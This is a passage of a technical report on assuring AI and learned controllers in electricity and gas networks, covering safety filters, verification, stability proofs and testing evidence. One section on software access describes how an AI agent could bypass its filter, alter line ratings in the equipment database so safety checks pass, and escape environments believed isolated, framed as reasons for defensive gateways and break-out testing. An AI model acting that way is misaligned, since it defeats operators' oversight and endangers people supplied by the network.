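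Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, developed a method for deriving the switching conditions automatically. In a simulated microgrid (a small local power network), their design maintained safety even when they attacked the neural network in charge. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the baseline controller, so engineers can use one that works well but is hard to verify.

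*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the traditional design, the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over. The paper's version can return control to the neural network. An unnecessary switch therefore does less harm, but the two controllers might pass control back and forth.

The Simplex architecture suits gas pressure control better than power congestion management. For gas pressure, a mechanical regulator at a fixed, fairly high setting is an obvious baseline controller. An overloaded power line has no equally safe default, since doing nothing leaves the overload in place. The baseline controller would have to take a crude action, such as curtailing every wind farm in the zone until the overload clears. This is easy to verify but expensive, so the company will be tempted to set the switching point too late.

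### What verification of a neural network proves

Formal verification proves that a neural network meets a stated condition for every input in a given range, whereas testing checks only a finite number of inputs. It can prove, for example, that no line exceeds its rating for any combination of demands between 60% and 100% of nominal. Software can do this because a neural network is a long chain of simple operations. Starting from the range of inputs, the software calculates the range of possible results for each operation in turn until it reaches the outputs.

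The calculated ranges tend to be too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, the simplest version of the method puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Splitting the problem into pieces narrows the ranges. For x between 0 and 0.5, the same calculation gives −0.5 to 0.5. But the number of pieces can grow enormously with the size of the neural network. For medium-sized power systems, *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) therefore uses sampling instead, which may miss a rare dangerous input.

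Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, applied verification to test systems of 57 to 793 buses. Their neural networks have three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons each, and estimate the cheapest way to run generators within the limits. In 5,000 tests on the 793-bus system, a network that predicts voltages broke the voltage limits by at most 1% of nominal voltage. The proven bound on the worst breach was 5,300%. That figure is physically absurd and mostly reflects how loose the calculation was. Penalising large bounds during training reduced the bound to 35%.

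That is a big improvement, but it still doesn't guarantee safety, since networks often allow voltage to vary by only about 5% either way. Giraud and colleagues claim to have verified all operating constraints, meaning that they calculated a worst-case bound for each one. Only a few of the bounds are zero, such as the one for line flows on the 57-bus system. The true worst cases may be much milder than the bounds, but nobody has proved that they are.

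Even a bound of zero would have three limitations. The proof varies only the demands on a fixed network, so it does not apply when a line is out of service. It also covers the voltages that the neural network predicts, which imply different demands from the real ones. On the 793-bus system, the active power implied for individual loads matched the real demand to only 84.9% on average after the new training. Finally, each proof covers a single moment, so it does not account for how quickly generators can change their output.

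The 2026 proof by Albustami and colleagues covers behaviour over time, but only for conventional controllers on small networks. A company could not use either method to prove the safety of a learned controller acting minute by minute on a national grid. It would have to rely on limits around the controller and on tests.

### Where the limits fail

A filter can fail because its model of the network is slightly wrong. In the 70-millibar example, suppose the model underestimates every rise by a tenth of a millibar and the AI system keeps requesting more pressure. The pressure passes 75 at the eleventh step and settles at 75.5. With γ = 1, it would pass the limit at the first step but settle at 75.1, because that filter also corrects a breach faster. A cautious γ delays the breach but does not prevent it, and can make it larger. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement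 Learning* (2026) mentions one remedy, which is to tighten the condition to allow for the largest expected error. An extra tenth of a millibar of margin is enough here, but if the true error is two tenths, the pressure again settles at 75.5.

Delays cause similar problems. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) notes that engineers often design filters as if they acted continuously, but real filters act in steps and need time to calculate and communicate. In the most severe test by Albustami and colleagues, each step lasted 20 milliseconds, while the filter's calculations took 15 milliseconds on average and up to 87.

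Bad measurements are harder to guard against. If the sensor reads 2 millibars too low, the filter will let the true pressure approach 77 millibars while every check passes. Monitoring may detect the fault, but containing it takes a device that does not use the same sensor, such as a mechanical relief valve. Engineers can, however, calculate the effect of small errors. In *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) designed filters for the electronics that connect sources such as solar plants to the grid. Each filter uses only local estimates of the frequency and its rate of change. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese derived bounds on how far errors in those estimates could push the frequency past its limit.

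Sometimes no available action meets the condition. Suppose the filter requires a pressure of 71 millibars or less. If a biomethane plant keeps feeding gas into the main while customers burn less, the pressure may rise from 70 to 73 millibars even with the regulator fully closed. A filter that blocks every action that breaks the condition would then prevent the regulator from closing, even though closing it is the best action available. Albustami and colleagues instead let their filter break the condition at a penalty, which keeps the breach small. This is sensible, but the guarantee no longer holds at that point, and the operator needs to know immediately.

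Actions that are each permitted can also cause harm together. Suppose a line has a margin of 10 megawatts and γ is 0.2, so that one controller may use 2 megawatts. If ten controllers, each with its own filter, act at the same moment, they could use 20 megawatts and overload the line by 10. With n controllers, the guarantee holds only if n × γ is at most 1, or if someone has divided the margin among them beforehand.

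A single controller can also do damage by using up something its filter does not measure. The 100-kilometre gas pipe described earlier releases about 64,000 cubic metres for each bar of pressure it loses. If a controller lets 40,000 cubic metres an hour more flow out than in, the pressure falls by only about 0.6 bar an hour and may stay well above its minimum. After 16 hours it has dropped by 10 bar, and the network has lost linepack it needed for the evening peak. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) describes a related weakness in the standard filter, which minimises the correction at the present step and ignores what it will have to correct later. Companies can add a daily cap on the gas drawn from storage, or calculate h from a forecast of the whole evening.

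According to *Cascading of Fluctuations in Interdependent Energy Infrastructures* (2014), fluctuating gas withdrawals affect pressure along the whole pipeline, most strongly near the places where the flow changes direction. A cap on withdrawals at each exit point would therefore not show where the pressure will change most.

### Limits on software access

A filter is useless if the AI system can bypass it. Bypassing is easy to prevent for an optimiser that only outputs a few numbers. A language-model agent that runs programs and holds passwords has many more routes to the equipment, and an instruction not to operate circuit breakers does not block any of them.

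The delegated scope should determine what the AI system can access. The system needs to read measurements and send a small number of set-points. A gateway on a separate computer can accept those set-points if they are within their permitted ranges and reject every other message. The AI system should not be able to change the gateway, the filter or its own permissions.

The AI agent should not be able to change the data that its safety checks use. An agent that can write to the equipment database could raise a line's rating from 100 to 130 megawatts without sending any command to the network. The filter would then allow a flow of 120 megawatts, and the software that checks the N-1 rule would report no problem, even though the flow exceeds the line's real limit.

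In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems during testing from environments their developers believed were isolated. A network company should therefore have specialists try to break out of the AI system's environment before handover and after every major software change, rather than accept a diagram of the connections as proof of isolation. The company also needs some protection that no software can alter, such as a mechanical relief valve. A relay that accepts new settings remotely does not fully meet this requirement.

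## Keeping the network stable under automatic decisions

A controller can keep each of its actions within limits and still make the network oscillate, because each correction changes the measurement that determines the next one. A network and its controller have closed-loop stability if together they settle after a disturbance instead of oscillating or diverging. Engineers cannot establish this by examining the controller alone, since a controller that works well on one network may be unstable on another.

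Frequency stability means that the frequency settles close to its normal value after a power station or a large customer disconnects. Voltage stability means that voltages settle at acceptable levels after a disturbance. Without it, voltages can keep falling because the lines cannot deliver the power customers demand. Gas-pressure stability means that pressures along a pipe return to a steady pattern after supply or demand changes, without compressors and regulators endlessly counteracting each other.

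### Gain and delay

Suppose a line should carry 40 megawatts and carries x megawatts more than that. At each step a controller removes a fixed fraction g of the deviation, which engineers call its gain. The next deviation is:

> x(next) = (1 − g) · x

With g = 0.5, a deviation of 8 megawatts shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. With g = 1.5, the controller overshoots and the deviation goes from 8 to −4, then 2, then −1, but it still shrinks toward zero. At g = 2, the deviation alternates between 8 and −8 forever, and above 2 it grows. The loop is therefore stable for 0 < g < 2.

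If the measurement arrives one step late, so that x(next) = x − g · x(previous), the stable range shrinks to 0 < g < 1. Setting g = 1 would remove the deviation in one step if there were no delay, but here the deviation cycles through 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0 because the controller keeps correcting a deviation it has already removed.

Adding a second controller can make a deviation grow, just as a delay can. Suppose two controllers with g = 1.2, one running a battery and the other a wind farm, act on the same line without delay. Either alone would turn a deviation of 1 megawatt into −0.2 megawatts. Together they subtract 2.4 times the deviation, so x(next) = −1.4 · x, and the deviation goes from 1 to −1.4, 2.0, −2.7 and 3.8 megawatts.

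Capping each action stops the oscillation from growing but does not end it. If neither controller may change its output by more than 5 megawatts per step, the flow ends up alternating between about 44.6 and 34.6 megawatts. On a line with a 50-megawatt limit, both controllers stay within every limit on action size and network state. But the battery and the wind farm switch between raising and lowering their output at every step, which wears out equipment and leaves less margin for the next fault. Large networks can also oscillate without any AI, as the Spanish and Portuguese grid did in the half-hour before the blackout of April 2025.

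A stable control loop can still break a limit. The flow might settle above its limit, at 55 megawatts, or the frequency might dip too far before it recovers. A company therefore needs separate evidence that the loop is stable and that it stays within limits.

### Proving that a network will settle

Engineers can simulate a controller from a thousand starting points and still miss one from which it oscillates. A Lyapunov function can cover every starting point at once. It is a number V, calculated from the state of the network, that is zero when the network is at rest and positive otherwise. V measures the distance from rest, unlike the margin h in a safety filter, which measures the distance to a limit. If V falls at every step from every starting point, the network has to come to rest, as a ball that only rolls downhill ends up at the bottom of a bowl.

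For the single controller without delay, V = x² works. Each step multiplies V by (1 − g)², so with g = 1.2 it falls to 4% of its previous value. With the two controllers, each step multiplies V by 1.96, so it grows.

Even a small complication makes V harder to find. With a one-step delay and g = 0.9, a deviation of 1 is followed by 1, 0.1 and −0.8. The swings eventually die out, but x² rises from 0.01 to 0.64 in the last step, so V has to include the previous deviation as well. Real power networks have many more variables and nonlinear equations, and there is no general method for finding V for them. Failing to find a V doesn't show that a network is unstable.

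### Learned controllers with a stability proof

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because nobody writes the rule the controller follows. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) reported that most earlier work neglected stability and that researchers checked it through simulation.

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020) show in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* why simulation during training is not enough to ensure stability. They trained controllers on a model of the New England grid with 39 buses and 10 generators to limit frequency deviations with little control effort. In one version, the neural network could learn any response. Its training score levelled off at a reasonable value, as it should when training succeeds, but the controller produced very large oscillations when they ran it. Each training run covered only two seconds,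 and training can check only a finite number of runs.

For the other version, Cui and colleagues built a Lyapunov function from the kinetic energy of the generators' deviations from a common frequency, the energy associated with the angles between buses, and a small correction that links the two. They found that, to make this function decrease, the controller at each bus must do nothing when the frequency is normal, add power when it is low and remove power when it is high, and must never respond less to a larger deviation than to a smaller one. They built the neural network out of straight segments whose slopes cannot have the wrong sign, so training can change the shape of the response but cannot break the condition.

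The proof assumes lines without losses, constant voltages, and angles of less than 90 degrees between neighbouring buses. Under these assumptions, the guarantee does not depend on the network's layout. In simulations with more detailed generators, the controller's average cost was about 11% lower than that of the best linear droop control, the conventional method in which output changes in proportion to the frequency deviation.

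The guarantee is weaker without the assumption that the network has no losses. Cui and Zhang (2021), in *Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability*, had no formula for V on networks with losses, so they trained a second neural network to serve as V and penalised the controller for actions that failed to reduce it. The controller was stable in their case study. However, the 2020 paper had called penalties for leaving a prescribed range ad hoc and argued that stability should be a hard constraint. Some of that criticism applies here, because a penalty discourages violations at the points visited in training but does not prove that the controller reduces V at every point.

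For voltage, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, used a 49-bus model of the campus network at the University of California, San Diego. Thirteen solar plants adjust their reactive power. A neural network calculates a target for each plant from the voltages, and at every step the plant moves a fraction ε of the way to its target. The Lyapunov function is a weighted distance between the present voltages and their final values. It falls if the targets, taken together, decrease as voltages rise, and if ε is below 1 and also meets this condition:

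> ε < 2 / (1 + L²X²)

L is the steepness of the neural network's response, and X measures how strongly reactive power affects the voltages. This is the earlier condition on the gain, extended to a whole power network. If L times X is 2, ε has to be below 0.4.

Yuan and colleagues trained the controllers on 22 days of data and tested them on a later day. Compared with no control, a combined measure of voltage deviations and losses fell by 67.5% when the plants could not communicate and by 70.6% when all of them could. A full optimisation with complete information reduced it by 80.8%. Part of that gap arises because the condition used to prove stability also rules out some controllers that would have been stable.

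A controller can keep the frequency within a limit at first and still be unstable. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment in which a simple linear controller learned to copy the decisions of an optimiser that keeps the frequency above a minimum. Without a stability constraint, the controller kept the first dip within the limit, but the frequency then diverged. When the constraint was included, the frequency settled.

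The linear controller could not handle disturbances of different sizes, so Kamal and colleagues trained a neural network with a Lyapunov condition built into the training. They tested it on a simulated 33-node microgrid with diesel generators and wind turbines. After a sudden imbalance of 0.75 megawatts, the frequency fell to about 59.35 hertz without the neural network and to about 59.5 hertz, the safety limit, with it. In some runs on a simplified model, the frequency still fell slightly below the limit. The proof guarantees that the frequency settles but does not limit how far it falls first.

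Both of these newer controllers learned by copying an optimiser, not by trial and error. The training method matters little for the proofs, which depend on the finished controller.

### What breaks the guarantee

These proofs all apply to a model of the network, and ordinary events, most commonly switching, can make that model wrong. Yuan and colleagues note that distribution grids often change layout. If a reconfiguration raises L times X from 2 to 3 in the voltage example, the upper bound on ε drops from 0.4 to 0.2. A company that runs its plants at an ε of 0.3 then no longer has a proof of stability, although the network may well remain stable. A controller with permission to operate busbar couplers, like the one in the ten-substation delegation described earlier, could invalidate its own stability proof.

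Equipment at its maximum output cannot correct a deviation any further. If a disturbance adds 3 megawatts to a line at each step and the battery can remove only 2, the deviation grows by 1 megawatt per step whatever the gain. Cui and colleagues' proof covers a design with output limits, while Yuan and colleagues imposed limits in the working controller but left them out of their analysis of the learned design. *Convexity and Optimal Online Control of Grid-Interfacing Converters with Current Limits* (2026), which concerns controllers without machine learning, proves that a single converter with a current limit will settle. In a simulated 14-bus network, four converters also settled, but each at its maximum current, with none to spare for the next disturbance.

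Delay is harder to include in a stability proof. The frequency proof by Cui and colleagues assumes an instant response. Yuan and colleagues treat communication delay as an outside error and show that small errors cause only small deviations. But in the example with one late measurement, the error grows along with the swings, so a result about errors of limited size does not prove that the network stays stable.

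Models often leave out the inverters, the devices that turn direct current from solar panels and batteries into alternating current. Their internal software reacts very quickly, and manufacturers often keep it secret. Yuan and colleagues leave inverter behaviour to future work. *Data-driven Communication and Control Design for Distributed Frequency Regulation with Black-box Inverters* (2025) proposes getting round the secrecy by designing the controller from measured data, which requires no prior knowledge of the grid's layout or inertia. Its stability guarantee assumes linearised equations, which are accurate only for small deviations, so the guarantee is least reliable after a large disturbance.

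A company should therefore write the assumptions of its proof into the delegated scope. If the proof assumes a certain layout and a maximum delay, the delegation should end when either assumption no longer holds.

### Slow waves in gas pipes

None of the proofs above covers gas networks, where delay is the main factor. A change in pressure travels through natural gas at roughly 400 metres a second, so its first effect reaches the far end of a 100-kilometre pipe after about four minutes. Friction spreads the change out, much as heat spreads along a metal rod, so most of the effect may take an hour or more to arrive. Doubling the pipe's length roughly quadruples this longer delay.

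The earlier example extends to longer delays. If measurements arrive d steps late, the loop is stable for:

> 0 < g < 2 · sin(π / (4d + 2))

This gives the limits of 2 and 1 already found for no delay and for one step. Suppose a controller adjusts a compressor every five minutes and the pressure at the far end responds an hour later, which is 12 steps. The controller's gain must then stay below about 0.13, so correcting 30% of the deviation each time would cause growing swings, even though it looks cautious. A real pipe responds gradually, not all at once after an hour, so the exact limit would differ.

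Near the limit, one swing in this example takes about 50 steps, or a little over four hours. An afternoon's test would show only one swing, which an engineer could easily mistake for the daily pattern of demand, but operators would have hours to notice the problem and stop the controller. The simplest remedy is for the controller to act less often. If it acts once an hour, the delay is only one step and it can use any gain below 1.

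Compressors need faster control than pipelines because they can be damaged within seconds. If too little gas flows through a centrifugal compressor for the pressure it works against, gas surges backwards in damaging pulses. A controller slow enough to suit the pipeline is much too slow to prevent these surges, so conventional automation should continue to prevent them by opening a valve to recirculate gas. Compressor stations in a row also affect each other. When one speeds up, the pressure at its inlet drops, and the station upstream may speed up in response. That raises the first station's inlet pressure again, and the first station slows down.

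Local gas mains, by contrast, respond within minutes or less, so two regulator stations feeding the same district can counteract each other's adjustments, as the battery and the wind farm did.

### Controllers owned by different companies

The battery and the wind farm in the example might well belong to different companies, neither of which knows the other's gain. *AI risks for energy networks* (Altabev and Haben, 2024), a report for the British innovation centre Energy Systems Catapult, warns that algorithms in different parts of the network may have conflicting objectives, which could lead to oscillations and higher costs for consumers. It also warns of a more serious risk, that an error in one algorithm could start a reinforcing feedback loop that ends in a wide-scale failure. The report draws on interviews and desk research, so it is better evidence of what concerns the industry than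 of how likely these failures are.

Conflicting objectives can do damage even without oscillations. Suppose company A's battery has a target flow of 40 megawatts on a line, company B's has a target of 44, and both controllers have a gain of 0.5. The flow settles at 42, but at every step A's battery takes another megawatt off the line and B's puts another megawatt on. After ten steps A's battery reaches its 10-megawatt limit, and the flow moves to 44. An operator who watched only the flow would have seen nothing wrong until then.

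A gas shortage could start a feedback loop between the two networks. If the shortage forces gas-fired power stations to produce less, the electrical frequency falls. Load shedding may then cut off electric compressors, which lowers the gas pressure further. Separate controllers for power and gas could each respond correctly to their own measurements and still accelerate the loop.

Controllers with the same objective can also cause problems when there are too many of them. The UK government gives the example of a local price anomaly that arises when hundreds of AI agents respond to the same signal at once. Suppose every battery in an area corrects 1% of a deviation at each step. Fifty batteries have a combined gain of 0.5, so the deviation halves each time. With 250, the combined gain is 2.5 and the deviation is multiplied by −1.5 at each step, so it changes sign and grows. This can happen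 without any software change, and every battery would pass a test on its own. With a one-step delay, the instability would start at 100 batteries.

Companies might be able to certify the stability of the whole network by each applying a test to its own equipment, if passing the test guaranteed that any combination would be stable. *Network-Independent Incremental Passivity Conditions for Grid-Forming Inverter Control* (Miller, Desai and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for inverters that use a method called Hybrid-Angle Control. The test is a form of passivity, which roughly means that a device never gives out more energy than it has taken in and so cannot sustain an oscillation. Inverters that pass can be connected to lines and other passive equipment in any layout, and the network will be stable even after large disturbances. However, conventional droop control fails the test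 for slow variations, so a grid that mixes old and new equipment does not get this guarantee automatically.

Cui and colleagues' frequency condition is also a local test, because a company can check the slope of its own controller's response without disclosing it. But their proof assumes an instant response, so it sets no upper limit on the gain. Real controllers act in steps on slightly old measurements, so the sum of all their gains matters, and someone has to divide the allowable total among the companies.

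Yuan and colleagues describe a more cooperative arrangement, in which the condition applies to the plants collectively, so one plant may break the usual rule if others compensate. In their test, plants with full communication did only about three percentage points better than plants that worked alone. That seems a small gain if competing companies must share measurements and trust each other's software to get it. Local tests look like the better choice, at least for voltage on a network of this size.

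Simulation could catch some of the problems that local tests miss. Energy Systems Catapult recommends a shared sandbox where companies test their systems together in realistic simulations, and a group where they report near-misses to each other. The sandbox tests would be limited by the quality of the models that companies supply, and they could not cover controllers connected to the network later.

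Britain has not decided who should do the certifying. In *AI deployment in electricity networks*, Yu recommends clear governance for increasing autonomy. The UK government is asking for evidence until 6 November 2026 on how to assure the whole system effectively, as opposed to individual applications.

The network operator is probably best placed to manage the combined effects of automatic controllers, whoever turns out to be legally responsible for them. It has the model of the network, knows when the layout changes, and can set conditions for connecting equipment. It would need a register of the automatic controllers in each area, with their gains and response times, and the right to test them together. This would be easier for a gas transmission company, which usually runs the compressors itself, than for a power distributor with thousands of privately owned batteries on its network. Each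 time someone applied to connect another battery, the distributor would have to work out how much of the total allowable gain was still unused.

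## How much testing would justify a handover

Nobody can yet formally verify a learned controller for a national grid, so a company has to rely heavily on tests. It would normally run them in stages, starting where mistakes do no harm and moving gradually towards the live network. The usual stages are historical replay, simulation with rare faults, shadow operation, human approval of each action, and limited live control.

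The company first has to define what counts as a failure. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the British nuclear regulator, warns that AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour, which limits what testing can achieve. For the ten-substation zone described earlier, the company might count as a failure any order outside the delegated scope, or any loading of a line above its permanent rating for more than five minutes.

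### From recorded data to the live network

In historical replay, engineers feed past measurements to the AI system and compare its choices with what operators did. This takes few resources and exposes crashes, impossible commands and obvious mistakes. But the record contains the effects of the operators' actions. If an operator curtailed a wind farm at 13:50, the overload that would have occurred at 14:00 is missing from the data, so the AI system is never tested on it.

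For power flows and voltages, engineers can partly avoid this problem by treating each snapshot of the network as a separate test and calculating what the proposed action would have done. This works poorly for a gas pipeline, where the linepack at noon depends on how the compressors have run since early morning, so gas companies need to simulate whole days.

In a simulation, the AI system's actions change the network, and engineers can add any fault they like. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) points out that controllers that use reinforcement learning need a simulator even before testing, because they cannot make their training errors on the physical network. A simulator can cover a thousand winters in a reasonable time, but it includes only the faults and equipment behaviour that someone has built into it.

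Shadow operation records the AI system's decisions on live data without carrying them out. It reveals late or missing measurements, slow calculations, and situations that nobody thought to simulate. It cannot show how the network would respond to the AI system's decisions.

The battery and the wind farm from the stability example each have a controller with a gain of 1.2. A line carries 8 megawatts too much. In shadow operation, each controller proposes to remove 9.6 megawatts, which looks like a slight overcorrection, while the operator fixes the problem by hand. In live operation, the two controllers would together remove 19.2 megawatts, leaving the flow 11.2 megawatts below its target, and their next correction would leave it 15.7 megawatts above. Months of shadow logs could look fine and never show this oscillation.

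On a gas pipeline, the hidden problem would develop more slowly. The controller described earlier would let a little more gas out of a pipe each hour than flows in. In shadow operation, the operators keep the pipe full, so each of its proposals starts from a healthy pressure and looks safe. If it were in charge, the pipe could run short of linepack by the evening peak.

When operators approve each action, the AI system's choices reach the network, but the operators filter out the worst ones, so a clean record depends on both the operators and the software. If they approve 9,800 of 10,000 proposals and nothing goes wrong, nobody knows what the other 200 would have done, and those 200 matter most for a handover. The company should simulate every rejected proposal and count the harmful ones as failures. This kind of test also requires operators to use the tool, and they hardly used Swissgrid's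 prototype.

In limited live control, the AI acts without operator approval within a small delegated scope. This provides the right kind of evidence, but companies begin in mild conditions. The gas district delegation described earlier runs from May to September, so even a perfect record there would be weak evidence of how the AI would perform on a January evening, when customers burn far more gas.

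### What a clean record proves

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure probability:

> p ≈ 3 / n

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than one in 10,000 decisions, a company needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the true failure rate were one in 10,000 or higher, the system would get through that many trials without failing less than 5% of the time. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials.

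A controller that decides every five minutes makes 30,000 decisions in 104 days. At that pace, one failure in 10,000 decisions means about ten failures a year. If each failure could cut off a town, the company would care more about failures per year than per decision. Showing that harmful events happen less than once in ten years takes about 30 system-years without a harmful event, counting the years of operation of all the systems in the test. For slower tasks, even reaching 30,000 decisions takes a long time. A tool that makes ten switching decisions a day needs over eight years.

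Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, put the problem another way in 1993. If all that anyone knows about a system is that it has run for t years without failing, the probability that it runs for another s years is roughly:

> t / (t + s)

After one year without a failure, the chance of a second is about 50%, and the chance of ten more is 9%. Even after 30 years without a failure, the chance of ten more is only 75%. These figures assume that every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test, which is too pessimistic for a carefully engineered controller. Even so, a short trial can prove little without other evidence.

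### Why the arithmetic fails for blackouts

The 3/n rule requires independent trials, but conditions on a network change slowly, so tests on snapshots taken close together are not independent. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes a learned agent that relieves overloaded lines in an East China province. The paper reports that the agent, tested on a third of 51,891 network snapshots, brought the flows on five important transmission corridors within their limits. If the tests were independent, about 17,000 without a failure would put the failure probability below one in 5,700. But the snapshots were five minutes apart, so 17,000 of them cover only about 60 days of operation. If each day counts as one trial, the upper bound on the failure probability is 5% a day.

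Running many controllers at once only partly solves the problem. Fifty zones that run the same software for a year provide 50 system-years, more than the 30 required, but they cover only one year of weather. If a programming error would make all 50 fail in a certain kind of storm, the test will miss it unless such a storm comes that year.

The trials also have to represent the system's working conditions. Tests of Grid Mind, a voltage-control agent from GEIRI North America, a research institute of China's State Grid, show how misleading unrepresentative trials can be. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested it in tens of thousands of scenarios on a simulated 14-bus network and reported promising results. Thayer and Overbye (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control*,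 reproduced the experiment. With all lines in service, their agent corrected the voltages in all 5,000 test cases, which by the 3/n rule puts the failure probability below 0.06%.

Thayer and Overbye then found that the agent used only two of its 3,125 available actions, because the network always started with voltages that were too high and two combinations of generator settings fixed every case. When they took one line out of service at the start of each case, in both training and testing, the success rate fell to 83.8%. The agent sometimes repeated the same useless action until the test ended. The 5,000 clean trials were therefore almost no evidence of how the agent would perform with a line missing.

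Blackouts tend to start in the conditions that a clean record covers least, such as a storm during maintenance combined with a wrongly set relay. A company cannot wait for enough of these combinations to occur, because over a 30-year test it would add so many lines, wind farms and batteries that the network from the first years would no longer exist.

### What simulation and prior evidence can add

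Engineers can simulate each dangerous condition separately. If two lines in a zone fail together twice a year, and the controller handles 3,000 varied simulations of this without a failure, it fails in at most about 0.1% of such cases. The condition then causes at most about 0.002 controller failures a year, or one in 500 years. Adding the failure rates for all the conditions gives an estimate for the whole zone.

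The estimate leaves out conditions that nobody listed. It also assumes the simulator is accurate, and extra runs cannot test that assumption. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator misrepresents how the zone's solar plants behave during a fault, a million clean runs leave that 1% unchanged. Comparing the simulator with recorded disturbances would help far more.

Prior evidence can shorten a live trial. A Bayesian calculation starts with a degree of belief about the failure probability and updates it after each test, but the result may depend on details of the initial belief that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian methods, which Littlewood, Strigini and others developed, need only one or two statements from experts and use the least favourable initial belief that fits those statements.

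Suppose experts are 90% confident, from the design and the simulations, that a controller fails in at most one in 100,000 decisions. The company wants 95% confidence that it fails in at most one in 10,000. In the least favourable case, the true figure is either exactly one in 100,000, with odds of 9 to 1, or just above one in 10,000. A clean trial is slightly more likely in the first case, so after n clean trials the odds are:

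> 9 · e^(0.00009 · n)

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes about 8,300 clean trials instead of 30,000. By the same reasoning, a little over eight clean system-years are enough instead of 30 if the experts are 90% confident beforehand that harmful events occur at most once a century. If they are only 50% confident, reaching the decision target takes about 33,000 trials, so the prior evidence saves no testing. The case for less testing therefore depends on whether the experts' 90% confidence is justified. Simulation results alone do not justify it, since the simulator may be wrong. A mechanical relief valve that works whatever the software does is a much better reason for confidence.

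### Learning to Run a Power Network

The best-documented simulation tests of AI for power networks come from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that RTE and its partners held from 2019 to 2023. Participants submitted controllers to keep a simulated network within its limits, and a run ended if any customers lost supply. The first edition used a 14-bus network and scenarios of one to three days. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) says that in some scenarios the overloads disappeared by themselves, to catch controllers that overreacted.

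Several early controllers did well on this small network. *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans, 2020) describes one that was trained on a single scenario and then ran a 14-bus network for a week in 965 of 1,000 tests. That is impressive for such a simple method, but a failure rate of 3.5% a week means nearly two failures a year.

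The competition at the end of 2020 was much harder. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes its two tracks, each with 24 hidden test weeks in five-minute steps. In one track, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, controllers had to cope with shares of renewable energy not seen in training. A controller scored 0 for a week if it lasted only as long as one that did nothing, 80 if it completed the week, and up to 100 if it also reduced costs.

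A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59.26 and 51.06. Every controller failed to complete the same nine weeks in the first track and the same seven in the second. Nearly all of the nine were in winter, when demand was high, and the seven had the largest shares of renewables. The average scores do not show that failures clustered in the hardest conditions. Even completing all 24 weeks would have shown only that a controller fails in fewer than about 12% of such weeks.

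Two other results from 2020 are useful for designing tests. One team tuned its controller too closely to the scenarios used for feedback during the competition and lost 10 points on the final hidden set. In the second track, a simple program that simulated a fixed list of 200 switching actions came second with 49.32, less than two points behind Baidu. A company that tests only its AI system would not find out whether a much simpler program does almost as well.

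Later work has improved on these results mainly on small networks. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of standard tests, developed with grid operators, in which controllers try to keep a network running for a month. The best controller lasted 99% of the month on average on the 14-bus network, but none lasted more than 29% on the networks with 36 and 118 substations. The controllers used common learning methods with at most 48 hours of computing, so a specialised controller might do considerably better. The paper also lists what the simulator lacks, including real operating data, networks of realistic size and an exhaustive check of the N-1 rule.

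*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, August 2026) reported a controller that plans by searching through possible sequences of actions. On the 14-bus network it lasted 98.43% of a four-week period on average, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. Zetto and colleagues say this effectively solves the 14-bus test. A network company would still want to know how many periods ended in a blackout. If each failure came halfway through, about 3% of the periods failed, which would mean a blackout about every two and a half years.

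The figure may also be too favourable, because it is the average of the best results from four training runs, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the test scenarios were separate from the training scenarios. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) says more generally that researchers often partly adapt their methods to a particular competition. The competitions are good for eliminating weak controllers, but a high score on a small simulated network does not justify skipping any later stage.

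### Trials in control rooms

Grid Mind's developers went further than the competitors and connected their software to a working control centre. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes its installation at State Grid's Jiangsu company in November 2019. Every five minutes, the agent read the state of a network of 45 substations around Zhangjiagang and calculated voltage settings for 12 generators. From 3 December to 13 January, it processed 7,249 snapshots and produced valid settings for 99.41% of them. Voltages were outside their limits in 1,019 snapshots, and the agent's settings corrected 1,014 of these completely and improved the other five.

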